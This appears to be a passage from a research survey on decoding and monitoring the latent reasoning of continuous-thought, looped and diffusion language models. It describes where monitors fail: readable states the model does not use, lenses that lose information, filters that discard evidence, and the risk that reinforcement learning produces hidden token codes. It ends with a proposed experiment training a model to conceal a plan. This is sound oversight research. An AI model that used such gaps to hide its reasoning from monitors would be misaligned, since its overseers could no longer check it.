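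When the models answered wrongly, the search found a valid solution in 24% to 36% of cases. A search for solutions to unrelated problems, with five attempts per question, succeeded in 2% to 8%, which suggests that the method does more than pick numbers from a long list until something fits.

A monitor wouldn't know the solution in advance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to reconstruct the reasoning from the thoughts alone. They guessed which calculation each thought represented, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as expected. If Carmen solved five crosswords instead of three, for example, the 30 should become 50. For the GPT-2 version of COCONUT, this gave a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage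 points lower for wrong answers, where a monitor might need the method most.

Most of these models were clearly doing recognisable arithmetic, but their thoughts were easier to read because the models had trained on written solutions made up of short equations, whose results could appear as single tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that models with less exposure to written reasoning might be much harder to decode. This is consistent with results from the looped model LOTUS, whose states rarely matched the written solution when it was trained without supervision on the written steps.

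#### Readable states that the model doesn't use

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested whether the answer depends on the results that the lens finds in CODI's thoughts. They used small versions of the model, by default with only three layers. In the simplest version of their task, the model receives three numbers and calculates

s₂ = x₁ × x₂ + 1, then s₃ = s₂ × x₃ + 1

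keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. With 6, 9 and 4, for example, s₂ is 5 and the answer is 21.

The logit lens gave the correct s₂ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 across the six thoughts. Liang and Pan then used activation patching, in which they gave the model a wrong value of x₂ and replaced its hidden state at one position with the state from a correct run. Patching at the marker just before the thoughts could restore accuracy completely. Patching restored about 80% at the first thought and up to about 70% at the second, but nothing at later ones.

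The intermediate result was readable in several thoughts where correcting it did not change the answer. Someone monitoring the model with only the logit lens would have seen six similar thoughts and might have concluded that the model was working throughout. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers, gives the same reason for combining the logit lens with interventions.

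On longer versions of the task, with four or more calculations, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results. The model may not have needed the earlier ones in full. For example, multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible values, so much of the information about earlier numbers no longer matters. When they divided by a prime number instead, so that multiplying by anything except zero lost no information, the signs of step-by-step reasoning largely disappeared and accuracy fell. In that case, the intermediate results were probably missing because the model had failed to do the calculation, not because they were hidden.

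### Decoding looped models

The end of each loop is a natural place to read a looped model's state, because it is always the same point in the network. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) did this for eight models in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. They passed the state after each loop through the model's own output layers and recorded when the most likely token stopped changing.

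In six of the models, including all four versions of Ouro, the first loop settled 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. LoopUS, a looped conversion of an ordinary model, settled 33% in its first loop and 96% by its second. Huginn also settled 33% in its first loop, but took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%.

The top token changed about as often on hard problems as on easy ones in the MATH benchmark, with the average varying by less than 0.08 changes per token from the easiest level to the hardest. On arithmetic, however, Huginn's top token changed more often as the numbers grew longer, from 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit ones, which is a small sign that Huginn does more work on harder arithmetic.

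These readings show what each model would write if it stopped looping. They can miss an intermediate result that never becomes a likely output. Many words in a written solution are easy to predict from the words before them, so a token can settle after one loop even if the model hasn't solved the whole problem by then.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used a method that can translate states from the middle of the calculation. It measures how small changes in a state h affect a later state h′ and averages this over many texts:

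J = average of ∂h′/∂h

J approximately translates the earlier format into the later one. Multiplying h by J and then by the output matrix gives a list of words. In one test, the prompt mentioned the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", and the lens had to find the unstated concept "Italy".

The method worked within a single loop of Ouro but not from one loop to the next. The second and third loops both represented "Italy", but translating from one to the other lost it. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scores a prediction after every loop. Each loop converts its conclusions into something close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back into its internal format.

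Ouro is easiest to read at the points where training required a prediction. At the ends of its first three loops, the top token from the logit lens matched the model's final prediction up to 92% of the time. One layer before the end of the last loop, it matched only 71% of the time. DiffusionGemma's predictions are also readable between passes but hard to decode inside them.

Huginn is scored only on its final prediction during training, and the lens worked over about two loops before the translation became unreliable. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for the end of each loop and found that Huginn maintains concepts across all 16 loops. They could get Huginn to put into words a concept it had computed itself 98% of the time, but none of 97 attempts worked with a concept they had inserted.

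These results make Lu and colleagues' negative finding on Huginn less conclusive, since a lens can miss information when its translation fails. But the results don't show that Huginn has a hidden chain of thought, because carrying a concept through many loops isn't the same as working through a sequence of steps.

### Following a calculation across steps

Even when every state is readable, a diffusion model's steps can be hard to follow. All 256 positions can change at once, and a list of likely tokens doesn't show which ones belong together. In the "New Angeles" example, a monitor would see "New" and "Los" at one position and "York" and "Angeles" at the next. The pairing is obvious because the names are familiar. If the model were considering two unfamiliar plans, the monitor might be unable to tell which words belonged to which plan.

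Engels and colleagues note that the order in which predictions appear helps somewhat, because it can show that the working settled before the answer. They would like to automate this kind of analysis so that a program could describe in words how the model filled a canvas.

Monitoring the intermediate states would also require a lot of reading. Twelve steps over 256 positions give 3,072 top predictions for a finished text of at most 256 tokens. Reading eight candidates per position at each step would bring the total to 24,576. Engels and colleagues suggest that developers might filter out duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. This would greatly reduce the reading, but it could remove the evidence that a monitor needs. In the "Gold" task, such a filter might discard the erased 3 because it resembles the digits around it.

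#### Whether readability will last

Engels and colleagues warn about heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes. Such training could make a token likely because the next pass uses it as a signal, even if the token has nothing to do with the text. DiffusionGemma's vectors still seem readable after some reinforcement learning, but that is weak evidence about the effects of much heavier training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test that could detect such a code. Researchers replace the words in an intermediate state with others of the same meaning and check whether the model still performs as well. A large drop would suggest that the model was using something other than the words' ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar wording can also hurt performance when there is no code. The test should be possible on DiffusionGemma, because researchers can build its vectors from any tokens they choose.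 It would complement the restriction experiments, which show how many tokens the model needs but not how it uses them.

Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research predicted that models' internal states will become harder to read as models grow, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results offer some support for this. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved COCONUT from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of problems with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points. But the larger COCONUT scored only 35.7% on school mathematics, compared with 30.1% for a model that answered directly, so it may have made little use of its continuous thoughts. For CODI, the same increase in size changed the share by no more than eight points.

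Better tools might also offset some of the difficulty. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct written reasoning steps from continuous thoughts with high fidelity. The study includes models of up to 8 billion parameters. A trained map can find information that the model never uses, but the paper reports that changing the thoughts along the directions it found improved the model's reasoning. None of this settles what will happen in much larger models, and DiffusionGemma is a single model, so its results can't show a trend across model sizes.

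All these experiments also studied models with no particular incentive to conceal anything. Engels and colleagues propose fine-tuning DiffusionGemma to plan during its denoising steps and keep the plan out of its final answer. Researchers would then know what was hidden and could check whether the intermediate tokens revealed it.
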